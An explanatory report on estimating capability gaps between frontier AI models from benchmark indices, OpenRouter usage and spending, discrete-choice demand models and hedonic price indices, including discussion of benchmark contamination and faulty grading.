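# Inferring capability gaps between frontier AI models from usage, prices and adoption

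## What is a capability gap, and why look for it outside benchmarks?

Large language models are AI systems that write text and computer code and, increasingly, carry out tasks on a computer. The most capable models at a given time, released or not, are called frontier models. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These companies mostly sell closed models, which customers can use only through the developer or its partners. Many of the developers that trail them, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba in China, publish open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run under a licence.

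A capability gap is the difference in what two models can do. Investors and customers care about its size, and so do governments that want to know how soon an ability in one company's model will be available to everyone. The usual evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a marking scheme. Economists have recently begun to look for evidence in the AI market, where they can observe which models people use and what they pay.

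### Distance and lag

A capability gap can be measured as a distance or a lag. Distance is the difference between two models on some scale. Lag is the number of months since the leader's models first reached the follower's current level. A small distance can go with a long lag if the leader has been improving slowly.

For example, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models on one scale, where OpenAI's GPT-4 (March 2023) scores 1.60 and GPT-4o (May 2024) scores 1.77. A rival that matched GPT-4 on the day GPT-4o was released would have been only 0.17 units behind, but fourteen months late. OpenAI's next few models came faster, with o1 (December 2024) scoring 2.28 and o3 (April 2025) scoring 2.51. A rival that matched o1 on the day o3 was released would have been further behind, by 0.23 units, but only four months late.

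Dividing the capability distance between two models by the leader's rate of progress gives a rough lag. Ho and colleagues estimate that the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67, and that the ten best models of late 2025 lay within about 0.2 units of each other. At that rate, 0.2 units is a lag of a little over four months. A gap in months therefore depends partly on how fast the leader was improving. They also find that the trend broke in April 2024, rising from 0.35 units a year to 0.69, so the same 0.2 units is nearly seven months at the older rate and three and a half at the newer one.

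*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) reports the gap between open and closed models as both a score difference and a time lag. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the best open model trailed the best closed one by 10.5% on average, and by 25.7% at the widest point, in April 2024. To measure lag, Nagle and Yue take the best closed model in each week and count the weeks until an open model equals it. The average lag fell from 27 weeks in the first half of 2024 to 13 in the first half of 2025. This method can't measure today's lag, because the figure is unknown until an open model catches up.

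### How a capability index works

The scale in these examples is a capability index: a single number per model, estimated statistically from its scores on many benchmarks. One benchmark cannot do the job for long. A test that separates this year's models was hopelessly hard for those of three years ago and will be trivial for those of next year. Ho and colleagues join many tests together with one equation:

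score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise as models improve. The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If α is 1, a model one unit more capable than that scores 73%, two units 88%, and three units 95%.

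Ho and colleagues collected 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks and had a computer search for the values of C, D and α that reproduce them most closely. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models' scores link their tests. The equation doesn't determine the scale's zero point or unit, so the study sets both by convention, giving an older benchmark called WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a steepness of 1. Epoch AI, the research organisation where three of the five authors work, maintains a public version called the Epoch Capabilities Index. It uses more convenient numbers (Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 is 150) and leaves out any model with fewer than four benchmark results.

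Summarizing each model's capability with one number is a simplification, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge. The number predicts most scores fairly well, but Anthropic's Claude models do better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models do the opposite. The gap between two models with such different strengths depends on the task.

Epoch AI describes its scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, disputes this. The climb from 50% to 73% counts as the same size as the climb from 73% to 88% only because of the choice of a logistic curve. Other curves fit the benchmark scores about as well and would space the models differently. The essay considers this first problem fairly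 minor, because the broad picture hardly changes from curve to curve.

Its second, more fundamental objection is that people design benchmarks to tell apart the models of the day. If new benchmarks cover increasingly narrow ranges of ability, models can seem to advance steadily while real progress slows. Increasingly wide ranges could likewise hide an acceleration. The equation can show whether progress is steady, slowing or accelerating only if we assume that every benchmark follows a curve of the same shape. Without that assumption, it can only rank the models.

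This matters more when the gap is expressed as a distance than as a lag, because a distance requires a scale with equal units. Stretching or squeezing the scale does not change the date on which the leader first passed the follower's present level, so a lag requires only that the models be in the right order. A lag read directly from release dates is therefore more reliable than a distance, but a lag calculated by dividing a distance by a trend is no more reliable than that distance.

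### The case against benchmarks

An index depends on the tests that go into it, and in 2026 several of the best-known tests turned out to have serious faults. One of these, SWE-bench Verified, is a set of 500 real programming problems from public software projects. A model is given a description of a bug and has to fix the code, and hidden tests check whether the fix works. OpenAI created this version in 2024, and its scores became standard in announcements of new models, but OpenAI withdrew its support in February 2026.

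OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, the first of which is faulty marking. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently, and found material flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a detail the description never mentioned, such as the exact name of a new function, and others checked for features that weren't requested. That makes about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the benchmark. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so a model could score only slightly higher without passing flawed problems.

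The second reason is contamination, meaning that test material had entered the models' training data. OpenAI probed one of its own models, one of Anthropic's and one of Google's, and found that each could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem text from memory for some problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible to solve fairly. In one of them, its written reasoning mentioned an option that appeared in the software's later release notes but not in the problem. Score differences near the top had come to reflect, in part, how much of the test was in each model's training data.

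Contamination distorts the measured gap more when it raises some models' scores more than others. Epoch AI reports some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune for benchmarks more than developers of closed models do. If so, Epoch's index understates the gap between open and closed models.

Faulty marking can also narrow the gap between the leading models' scores. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics* (2026) reports that experts audited six physics benchmarks and found errors in all of them that made frontier models look worse than they are. On the corrected questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found the right answer within four attempts more than 90% of the time. The corrections therefore exposed another problem, because a test has little left to measure when the best model scores above 90%.

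That second problem is saturation. On MaScQA, an established materials science benchmark, two of Alibaba's Qwen models score 94.8% and 94.9%, but on the harder problems of *FrontierMat* (2026) they are 18.7 percentage points apart. This can happen because the logistic curve is almost flat near the top. With a steepness of 1, a difference of 0.1 percentage points at 95% corresponds to about 0.02 units of capability. An index that combines many tests reduces the problem, as long as people keep writing harder ones.

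A model can also score highly and still be unreliable. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a photograph that have no steam above them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right every time, across repeated attempts and variants, those five averaged 85.8%, with scores from 80.5% to 92.4%. The stricter measure therefore widened the spread among them from about two points to about twelve. The absolute failure rates need careful interpretation, because the exam kept only questions that at least one of five models had got wrong in a preliminary trial. But a company that ran the same task ten thousand times a day would notice differences in reliability like those among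 the top five, which average scores barely show.

### What buyers' choices might add

Market data is attractive mainly because companies that pay for a model use it for their own work and bear the consequences when it fails. Their tasks are private, change constantly and have no published answer key, so a developer would find it hard to train a model on them in advance. The underlying method is what economists call revealed preference, which means inferring what people value from what they choose rather than from what they say. If customers keep paying several times as much for one model as for another with nearly the same benchmark scores, they may have found a difference that the benchmarks missed.

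The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy made an early version of the argument in April 2025, after a paper questioned the fairness of a popular leaderboard based on users' votes. As Simon Willison reported on his blog, Karpathy proposed ranking models by their traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, because its customers have "real use cases (not toy problems or puzzles)".

Market data need caution as evidence of capability for two reasons. First, they are less independent of benchmarks than they look, because buyers also read leaderboards. If a firm picks a model for its benchmark score without testing alternatives, its choice adds no information beyond that score. Second, customers choose a whole product, and capability is only one part of it. Nagle and Yue found that closed models handled about 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter in mid-2025, at roughly six times the price of open ones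 and with a benchmark lead of only about 10%. (A token is the unit of text, often part of a word, that providers use to measure and bill usage.) The benchmarks may understate the lead, but Nagle and Yue lean towards other explanations, such as the difficulty of switching, trust in a brand, or buyers not knowing that a cheaper model would be good enough. Usage figures alone cannot show which explanation is right.

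"Market data" covers several kinds of record, and different organisations hold them.

| Kind of data | What it records | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Token counts | Text processed by each model | Developers and cloud companies, for their own customers; OpenRouter, which publishes its totals |
| List prices | Advertised dollars per million tokens | Public on sellers' websites; trackers such as Artificial Analysis collect them |
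| Revenue | Money received, from all channels | Developers, who disclose it only now and then |
| Downloads | Copies taken of open-weight models | Hugging Face, the main site that hosts them |
| Subscriptions | Customers on a flat monthly fee | Developers of chatbots and coding tools |
| Business surveys | What managers report using and spending | Survey firms, statistical agencies and investors such as Menlo Ventures |

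None of these directly measures value to the buyer. Token counts come closest to a record of use, but a token is not a fixed amount of work. Some models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and that text is included in the count. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) found that the average request on OpenRouter grew from about 1,500 tokens of input to more than 6,000 in under two years, and the average output from about 150 to 400. A model's token count can therefore rise without more customers or more tasks. Quality-adjusted price indices for AI are built from list prices, which overstate what heavy users pay because sellers discount text that a customer sends repeatedly. Downloads are free, and many copies may never be run. A flat-fee subscription shows that the service is worth at least the fee to the subscriber, but little about how much more it might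 be worth. Surveys reach large firms that don't appear in public data, but they collect statements, which revealed preference was supposed to replace with observed choices.

### OpenRouter and its limits

Most public studies rely on OpenRouter because it sells access to nearly every developer's models and publishes data on their use. Software normally reaches a model through an API, an interface that accepts requests and returns answers. Each developer has its own API, but OpenRouter provides a single one for hundreds of models. According to *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), customers buy credit, pay a 5.5% fee on it, and can switch models with little effort. Where several companies host the same model, OpenRouter can also choose among them by price or speed. Its public *LLM Rankings* page lists tokens by model, spending by task, and the applications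 that send the most traffic.

The researchers had less data than OpenRouter does. Aubakirova and colleagues, who are from OpenRouter and one of its investors, Andreessen Horowitz, could see each request's time, model, length and billing country, but not its text. To find out what people used the models for, they relied on an automatic classifier that OpenRouter runs on about 0.25% of requests. Demirer and colleagues collected their data from OpenRouter's public pages, including archived copies.

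Nagle and Yue estimate that just under 1% of the market for running language models passed through OpenRouter in 2025. That share is uncertain because their estimates of the market's total size that year range from $35.1 billion to $60.4 billion. Liu (2026) reports in *中国大模型调用量连续30周第一！DeepSeek霸榜五周*, an article for the Chinese business newspaper Yicai, that OpenRouter handled 210 trillion tokens in the week of November 16 to 22, 2026, up from 7.18 trillion in a week a year earlier. Use elsewhere has grown too, so OpenRouter's share may now be higher or lower.

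OpenRouter's small sample is clearly skewed. Its customers are mainly developers who want to compare models or switch between them. Programming made up about 11% of tokens in early 2025 and more than half by the end of that year, according to Aubakirova and colleagues. In November 2026, software tasks accounted for 40.2% of spending, according to Liu. A model that excels at code will therefore look stronger on OpenRouter than it would among lawyers or students. More than half of the usage in the 2025 study came from outside the United States, judged by billing address. Single customers can also shift the totals, as in May 2025, when one large account caused a visible jump in the use of software tools.

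Much of the market does not appear in OpenRouter's data. Liu lists developers' own APIs, cloud platforms, private installations and consumer apps among the missing channels. Big companies tend to sign contracts directly with a developer or a cloud provider, and anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model on it. Nagle and Yue argue that these omissions make their central finding, that customers underuse open models, conservative, because people who seek out a marketplace with many alternatives should be more willing than average to try open models, and even they mostly choose closed ones. This argument is plausible for OpenRouter's customers but weaker for the market as a whole, because the firms keenest on open models may run them on their own machines and so be missing from the data.

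Many of Demirer and colleagues' OpenRouter findings also hold in aggregated records of how firms use models on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. But during the period they studied, Azure sold OpenAI's closed models and not Anthropic's, so its records cannot show how business customers chose between the two companies' models.

The choice of unit matters as much as the choice of sample. In that same week of November 2026, six of the top nine models on OpenRouter by tokens were Chinese. Together they processed 111 trillion tokens, while the three American models processed 19 trillion. The ranking by spending was very different. In the largest category of coding work that Liu reports, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 received 22% of spending, and the DeepSeek model that led the token ranking by a wide margin received 5.2%.

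## How can a capability gap be read from market shares?

If two AI models cost the same and one has three times as many customers, most people would guess that it is the better model. Economists have a standard method that uses market shares, corrected for price differences, to estimate how much buyers value each product. The result measures a capability gap only if buyers can judge quality, can choose freely, want more capability, and differ little in their other tastes.

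### Four premises about buyers

Buyers can judge quality best when the work is easy to check. A programmer finds out within minutes whether new code runs, but a manager who uses a model to draft a market analysis may never learn that a cheaper model would have done as well, or that a more expensive one would have avoided a mistake. Oman Observer's *What are companies getting for all that AI spending?* (2026) describes American companies that encouraged staff to use as much AI as possible, then cut back after spending millions of dollars, still unsure how to measure its value. Such customers' choices are weak evidence about capability.

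Customers must be able to choose freely between models for market shares to indicate a capability gap, because a customer who cannot get one model reveals nothing about it by using another. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) tracked the daily use of 249 models on OpenRouter from January to April 2025. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro first appeared there as a free trial version that limited how much each developer could use it, so its early token counts partly reflected that limit.

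The third premise fails when a task is so easy that any model can do it, because the customer has no reason to pay for more capability. This is common, and the last part of this section covers it.

Economists call products vertically differentiated when all buyers agree which is better, and horizontally differentiated when some buyers prefer one and some the other, even at the same price. A capability gap is a vertical difference, but market shares reflect both kinds of difference.

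In Fradkin's data, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million tokens and Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25. On the Aider polyglot coding benchmark, Claude scored 60.4% with its reasoning mode off, and Gemini scored 72.9%. Claude still had more usage, and it was the most popular model in both of the coding apps that Fradkin examined, so price and the benchmark score can't fully explain buyers' choices. The cap on Gemini explains some of this. Fradkin also suggests three other possible reasons, only the first of which would be a capability gap: Claude may have been better in ways the benchmark missed, its brand may have attracted people, or coding tools may have worked better with it.

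### From shares to quality

In the standard demand model, each product has a score for each buyer, called utility, and the buyer picks the product with the highest score. Utility equals Q − b × p plus a personal taste term. Q is the product's quality, meaning its average value to buyers before they consider the price. The price is p, and b, the price coefficient, is how much a buyer dislikes paying one more dollar. The taste term varies from buyer to buyer and averages zero.

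If the personal tastes follow a certain hump-shaped distribution, which economists chose for its convenient algebra, the market share of model j is

share of j = exp(Qⱼ − b·pⱼ) ÷ [1 + the sum of exp(Qₖ − b·pₖ) over all models k]

The 1 in the denominator stands for the outside option, which is to buy none of the models. Its utility is set at zero, so that everything else has a point of comparison. Taking logarithms gives a much simpler equation:

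ln(share of j) − ln(share of the outside option) = Qⱼ − b·pⱼ

One could use this equation to predict shares from quality. Berry (1994), in *Estimating Discrete-Choice Models of Product Differentiation*, proposed running it backwards. Shares and prices are observable, so anyone who knows b can add b·pⱼ to the left-hand side and get Qⱼ. When we compare two models, the outside option cancels:

Q(A) − Q(B) = ln(share of A ÷ share of B) + b × (price of A − price of B)

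Suppose that model A has 30% of the market at $3 per million tokens, and model B has 10% at $1. The ratio of their shares is 3, and its natural logarithm is 1.10. A's customers chose it even though it costs $2 more, so its quality advantage must be larger than the shares alone suggest, by an amount that depends on b.

| | b = 0.1 per dollar | b = 0.5 per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of the share ratio | 1.10 | 1.10 |
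| Correction for price | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Quality gap | 1.30 | 2.10 |
| Sales of A for each sale of B, if prices were equal | 3.7 | 8.2 |
| Extra price at which A and B would sell equally | $13.00 | $4.20 |

The last two rows show that "gap" can mean more than one thing here. If buyers care more about price, A's lead is larger in units of utility but worth less in dollars. Neither figure measures distance on a capability index or a lead in months. The unit of utility also depends on how much buyers' other tastes vary. If those tastes became more diverse while both models stayed the same, the shares would move closer together and the calculated gap would shrink.

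The outside option cancels only when we compare models at the same moment. To tell whether both models improved over a year, we would need to know how much work went to neither. OpenRouter doesn't record that work, which includes what developers sent through other channels, did by hand or left undone. Other industries have the same problem, and *Demand estimation without outside good shares* (2026) is devoted to it.

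The result also depends on whether market share is measured in tokens or spending. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, had licensed access to OpenRouter's records of 380 trillion tokens from January 2024 to April 2026. In the final week, closed models processed 51.6% of the tokens and received 84.7% of the spending. Before any correction for price, the logarithm of the ratio between closed and open models is 0.06 by tokens and 1.71 by spending. Over the whole period, a standard index of concentration among developers fell by 26% when Borri and colleagues calculated it from tokens, but rose by 72% when they used spending.

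Neither tokens nor spending fits the demand model, which counts choices. Tokens give extra weight to long tasks and wordy models. Spending already includes the price, so adding b × p would count it twice. Request counts (54.8% to closed models that week) come closer, but a single developer's default setting can determine where millions of requests go.

### Quality includes everything that buyers value

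Q is whatever makes people choose a product at a given price. For AI models, Fradkin lists speed, reliability of service, licence terms, the length of text a model can take in, how well it works with a particular app, and "vibes". Q also includes brand and habit. Unlike market shares, blind preference votes remove brand from the comparison, because people compare two answers without knowing which models wrote them.

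The unmeasured part of quality can be large. In the classic application of the method, *Automobile Prices in Market Equilibrium*, Berry, Levinsohn and Pakes (1995) studied almost every car model sold in the United States over twenty years. Their data included each car's price, size, fuel economy and power relative to its weight, and whether air conditioning was standard. In their simplest regression, these facts left 61% of the variation in the cars' average utility unexplained. For AI, benchmark scores would take the place of measures like horsepower. If they left a similar amount unexplained, the remainder could reflect hidden capability or good marketing, and we could not tell which from market shares alone.

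The simple model also wrongly predicts how buyers switch between products. Berry and colleagues give the example of a Mercedes and a Yugo, a very cheap car of the time, with equal market shares. If the price of a BMW rises, the model predicts that equal numbers of BMW buyers will switch to each, because predicted switching depends only on market shares and not on how similar the cars are. AI models also have close and distant rivals. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its users came mainly from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Fradkin saw no obvious drop in the use of competitors.

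Berry and colleagues fix this by letting buyers differ in how much they value each feature, so that people who like powerful cars tend to switch to other powerful cars. Quality then has no simple formula, so a computer has to find it by trial and error. It guesses each product's average utility and calculates the shares that would follow. It then raises the guess for any product whose calculated share is below the real one and lowers it for any whose share is too high. Berry and colleagues prove that repeating this adjustment always leads to a single answer. But the calculation uses all the shares together, so the outside option's share now affects even the gap between two models.

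### Why the price coefficient is hard to estimate

So far we have assumed that we know b, but in practice we have to estimate it. Estimating it from prices and market shares alone gives the wrong answer, because companies charge more for better products, and better products often sell more. The lecture notes *Discrete-Choice Models of Demand* illustrate this with three invented brands. The cheapest costs $1.50 and has 25% of the market, the next costs $2.00 and has 30%, and the most expensive costs $2.50 and has 45%. Someone who ignored quality would conclude that raising the price attracts customers.

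The usual remedy is an instrument, something that affects a product's price but is unrelated to its hidden quality. Berry and colleagues used the features of other cars on sale as instruments, because a car with many close rivals has to be cheaper, however good it is. Without instruments, their price coefficient was −0.089, and demand appeared inelastic for 1,494 of 2,217 observations (each a car model in one year). Demand is inelastic when a 1% price rise loses less than 1% of sales, so a company in that position could make more profit by raising its price, and the result made little sense. With instruments, the coefficient was −0.216, and only 22 observations remained inelastic. *Testing Firm Conduct* (2023), which uses the same framework, reports an even bigger change. Its average elasticity, the percentage change in sales when the price rises by 1%, went from −1.32 to −4.92 with instruments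 and to −6.31 in the full model.

In the example above, an error of this size, such as taking b to be 0.1 when it is really 0.5, would put the capability gap at 1.30 instead of 2.10. When the leader is more expensive than the follower, the usual bias understates the leader's advantage.

The bias may also affect what is known about demand for AI models. Aubakirova and colleagues conclude from OpenRouter's data that overall demand for models is inelastic, and infer that many users will pay extra for quality or stability. But comparing expensive models with cheap ones has the same problem as comparing the three invented brands. They also find that businesses with critical tasks pay high prices while hobbyists favor cheap models. If so, no single value of b describes both groups.

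Good instruments for AI models are scarce. Berry and colleagues had to assume that a car's hidden quality was unrelated to the measured features of the cars on sale, which they called a strong assumption. It is harder to defend for AI developers, who can change a model or its launch date within weeks of a rival's announcement. Price changes would help, but Demirer and colleagues found that closed models usually keep their launch price. Weighted by usage, closed models' prices changed in 0.9% of weeks, compared with 10.5% for open-weight models. Companies that resell the same closed model also charge nearly identical prices for it.

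Demirer and colleagues therefore turned to open-weight models, which often have several competing hosts. Suppose three companies host the same DeepSeek model and one of them cuts its price. The model is the same everywhere, so if tokens move to the cheaper host, the price is the likely reason. The study has 32,539 observations, each covering one host of one model on one day. It relates the logarithm of tokens processed to the logarithm of the price, controlling for the host's speed, its delay before answering and the maximum length of text it accepts.

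When the regression controlled only for date, the elasticity was −0.55, but this estimate pools cheap, weak models with expensive, strong ones. Giving each model its own baseline, so that the regression compared hosts of the same model, nearly doubled the elasticity to −1.08. A third version gave each model a separate baseline for every day and each host a separate baseline for every model it offered. This removed lasting differences between hosts, such as a reputation for reliability, and gave an elasticity of −1.11, with a standard error of 0.22.

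These numbers describe how customers move between sellers of an identical model. They don't measure how many people would leave Claude for Gemini if Claude's price went up. Customers are probably less willing to switch models than hosts over price, because switching models changes the answers more. OpenRouter also chooses hosts automatically, so some of the movement may not reflect customers' decisions. The figure of −1.11 is therefore best treated as a rough ceiling on how strongly customers react to a model's price. Demirer and colleagues, who wanted it to judge whether cheaper tokens would increase total spending, called it preliminary.

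When Borri and colleagues repeated the three regressions with their licensed data, the first two results were similar, at −0.45 and −1.17, but the third was +0.28 and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Its margin of error runs from about −0.4 to about +1.0, so the two studies really do disagree. Buyers are unlikely to prefer higher prices, and the sign may be positive because hosts charge more when they are busy. Borri and colleagues also found a problem with the price data. Demirer and colleagues had only advertised prices, and their average hardly changed during 2025, whereas the average price that customers paid fell by about 30%.

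The range of estimates covers both columns of the table above. In the simple model, a product's elasticity is −b × price × (1 − its share). For model A, a price coefficient of 0.5 gives an elasticity of −1.05, close to Demirer and colleagues' preferred figure. A coefficient of 0.1 gives −0.21, which is within Borri and colleagues' margin of error. The profit argument used for cars would favour the higher coefficient, because at an elasticity of −0.21 the seller of model A could earn more by raising its price. But the argument is weaker here than it was for Ford or BMW, because AI developers competing for growth may keep prices low on purpose.

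### When more capability wins no more customers

Even with a perfect estimate of b, the method would fail if buyers had stopped caring about extra capability. In the model from *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (Hao and Merrill, 2026), each customer has a minimum quality, below which an AI model is useless to them and above which they will pay for it. Demand for a better AI model then depends on how many customers have a minimum between the old level and the new one.

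If customers buy the cheapest model that is good enough for each task, an improvement in capability changes market shares only when it lets a model do tasks it couldn't do before. In an invented market of 100 equally large tasks, 70 need a score of 0.4 on a capability scale from 0 to 1, another 20 need 0.6, and the last 10 need 0.7. The follower scores 0.6 and is cheap, while the leader scores 0.7 and is expensive, so the follower gets 90 tasks and the leader gets 10. If the leader's developer then releases a version that scores 0.9, the gap triples from 0.1 to 0.3, but the shares stay at 90 and 10 because no task needs more than 0.7. If instead the follower improves from 0.6 to 0.7, it takes the whole market.

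Real customers seem to do much of their work with models well below the frontier. Demirer and colleagues gave tokens on OpenRouter the benchmark score of the model that processed them, and could do this for 87% of tokens. The scores come from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, whose Intelligence Index combined eight tests, and the study expresses them on a scale from 0 to 1. The median token's score rose from 0.30 in January 2025 to 0.44 at the end of the year. By then the best available model scored above 0.7, but roughly nine in ten tokens went to models scoring about 0.6 or lower. This finding depends only on the order of the models, so it holds even if the steps on the index are unequal. Demirer and colleagues also report that demand on Azure was not concentrated on frontier models.

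Firms are using lower prices to buy better AI and not just cheaper AI, according to a passage from the 2026 journal version of the study, quoted in the German-language newsletter *LLMs werden radikal billiger*. That could plausibly explain the rise in the median. But the models on offer also improved during the year, so the median would have risen even if customers had always stayed the same distance behind the best model.

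The capability customers use depends heavily on the task. Between November 7 and December 6, 2025, the average capability score was 0.51 for programming, 0.47 for science, 0.37 for trivia and 0.32 for translation. Prices varied even more. Customers paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens for search engine optimisation (making web pages rank higher in search results) and $0.17 for translation. They paid the least, $0.16, for legal work, where mistakes can be expensive, so the stakes of a task are a poor guide to what people pay for it.

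Inferring a capability gap from market shares alone can go badly wrong, as translation shows. It was the most concentrated use on OpenRouter in 2025, at almost 8,000 on an index where 10,000 is a monopoly. A market reaches that level when one supplier has nearly nine tenths of it. At equal prices, the demand model would turn shares of 88% and 12% into a quality gap of 2.0, about as large as the bigger gap in the first example. But the average translation token went to a model with less than half the score of the best one available. Customers may have had excellent reasons for their choice, such as speed or fluency in a particular language, but one supplier's dominance in translation is not evidence of who was at the frontier.

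Because models' shares differ between uses, total shares can also change when the models themselves haven't. Suppose that model A has 60% of programming and 10% of translation, and model B has 20% and 70%. If the two uses are equally large, B leads by 45% to 35%. If programming grows to 80% of the market, A leads by 50% to 30%. Someone who looked only at the totals could wrongly conclude that A had overtaken B in capability. This matters on OpenRouter, where programming's share of tokens grew quickly in 2025.

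AI developers' spending suggests the opposite. Hao and Merrill calculated how quickly the value of extra quality would have to diminish for today's spending on training to maximise profit. On their scale, −1 means that each further unit of quality adds as much to the price customers will pay as the one before, and higher values mean diminishing returns. Their result was about −0.77, which means returns would hardly diminish. The calculation assumes a single developer with no competitors and plenty of training data, and it shows what would justify the spending, not what buyers want. Still, developers have the best view of their own customers, and they are investing as if many valuable tasks remain beyond current models. If they are right, usage that now seems unaffected by capability could shift quickly once a model can do some of those tasks.

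Market shares should be most informative for work that weaker models cannot do. Programming is the closest match among OpenRouter's public categories, but it includes both easy tasks, such as renaming a variable, and hard ones, such as redesigning a database. Anthropic's models were widely preferred for programming until August 2025, when xAI released Grok Code Fast 1. xAI promoted the model as fast and cheap, and some coding apps offered it for free. To see a capability gap in these data, one would have to separate the hard tasks from the easy ones.

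## How do price studies measure quality, and can they be run in reverse?

Market shares alone do not separate hard tasks from easy ones, but prices might help. A developer that charges ten times as much as a rival presumably expects some customers to find its model worth the money. Economists have studied the link between price and quality for decades, mostly to measure how fast a product's price falls after adjusting for improvements in quality. One would have to run their method in reverse to infer a capability gap from prices.

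### How a price index allows for quality

The simplest way to track prices is a matched-model index, which follows the price of each product for as long as it stays on sale and averages the changes. This works well for sugar, which is the same from year to year, but badly for products that improve mainly when a new version replaces an old one. As Demirer and colleagues point out, Anthropic launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its successor, Claude 4 Sonnet, at nearly identical prices. Customers who switched got a better model for about the same price, but a matched-model index would show no change, because neither model's own price moved.

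Economists had the same problem with computers and solved it with hedonic regression, a statistical model that relates a product's price to measured characteristics such as clock speed, memory and hard-disk storage. The model estimates how much each characteristic adds to the price. Economists can then estimate the current price of last year's specification, even if nobody makes that machine any more.

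The choice of method can greatly change the answer. Zhu (2026) gives the example of microprocessors in *The Price of Intelligence*. Once chipmakers stopped cutting the posted prices of chips already on sale, the official producer price index, which matched models, understated how fast computing power was getting cheaper. American statisticians still use matched models for software in the consumer price index.

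For AI models, the simplest hedonic equation has a single characteristic:

log price = constant + gradient × capability + month effect

The constant sets the general price level in the starting month. The gradient is how much the log price rises with each extra unit of capability among models on sale in the same month. The month effect is that month's log price minus the starting month's for models of equal capability, so when it falls, a given capability is getting cheaper. Real prices never fit the equation exactly. The difference, called the residual, contains every influence on price other than capability and date.

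Logarithms turn ratios into differences. With a gradient of 0.56, a model one unit more capable costs exp(0.56) times as much, or 75% more. If the month effect falls by 0.51, the price of a given capability falls by 40%.

The meaning of the gradient depends on how competitive the market is. Sherwin Rosen's 1974 paper on hedonic prices analysed a competitive market with many varieties of a product on sale. At each point on the price curve, the price of slightly more quality equals both what the buyers at that point would pay for it and what the sellers there must spend to provide it. This holds only for small steps, so someone who buys a cheap model might value a frontier model's extra capability at far less than the difference in price.

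Ariel Pakes's 2003 study of personal computers dropped the assumption of perfect competition. When there are few sellers, price is cost plus a markup that depends on what rivals offer. The gradient then reflects buyers' tastes, production costs and the strength of competition, so a new rival can change it even if tastes and costs stay the same. This describes frontier AI better than perfect competition does, because only a few companies sell it.

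Pakes also showed that a hedonic index still sets an upper limit on how much the true cost of living has risen. A buyer given enough money to get the same quality at the new prices is at least as well off as before, and may be better off by choosing something else.

### The falling price of a given capability

Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, applied the equation to text and code models sold through APIs. The price data are 21,024 list prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers between February 2024 and August 2026. Most come from copies of Artificial Analysis's web pages saved by the Internet Archive. Each price is a weighted average of a model's input and output prices, with input weighted three to one. Zhu estimated the capability of 782 models from 4,605 scores on 64 benchmarks, using a method similar to Ho and colleagues'. Prices and capability estimates were both available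 for 500 models, and the main results use 496 of them.

Zhu calculated four indices. The three with no dates in the table run from January 2025 to July 2026.

| Index | How it works | Annual fall in log price (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Jevons index | Averages the monthly price changes of all listings on sale in both months | 0.07 |
| Matched-model chain | Follows each listing's price over its life and links the changes | 0.07 |
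| Pooled hedonic index | Fits one regression, with one gradient, to the whole period (February 2024 to July 2026) | 0.26 (−0.14 to 0.62) |
| Rolling hedonic index | Fits a new regression to every 13-month stretch and keeps the change in its last month | 0.51 (0.11 to 0.89) |

Zhu chose the rolling index as the main result before running the analysis. It lets the gradient change over time, as it did in practice. The log fall of 0.51 means the price of a given capability dropped by about 40% a year, with an interval from 10% to 59%. The matched-model indices show a drop of 7%. They missed about 86% of the decline, with a wide interval from 37% to 97%.

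The hedonic change splits exactly into a price term and a quality term:

change in month effect = change in average log price − gradient × change in average capability

The average log price of the models on sale rose by 0.07 a year. Their average capability rose by 1.46 standard deviations over the eighteen months (a standard deviation measures the typical spread between models). At the estimated gradients, that improvement was worth 0.58 a year in log price, so the quality-adjusted log price fell by 0.51 a year (0.07 − 0.58). The whole decline came from better models, since average prices rose.

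The index also fell in steps. September and February 2025 account for half of the total fall, and May 2025 for another 14%. In each of those months, existing listings moved the log index by no more than 0.002. New listings accounted for the rest, and many were for small, cheap models such as OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-5 nano. When Zhu removed GPT-5 nano alone, the September fall shrank by 43%. The index can therefore drop sharply when a provider sells mid-level capability for much less, even if the frontier hasn't advanced.

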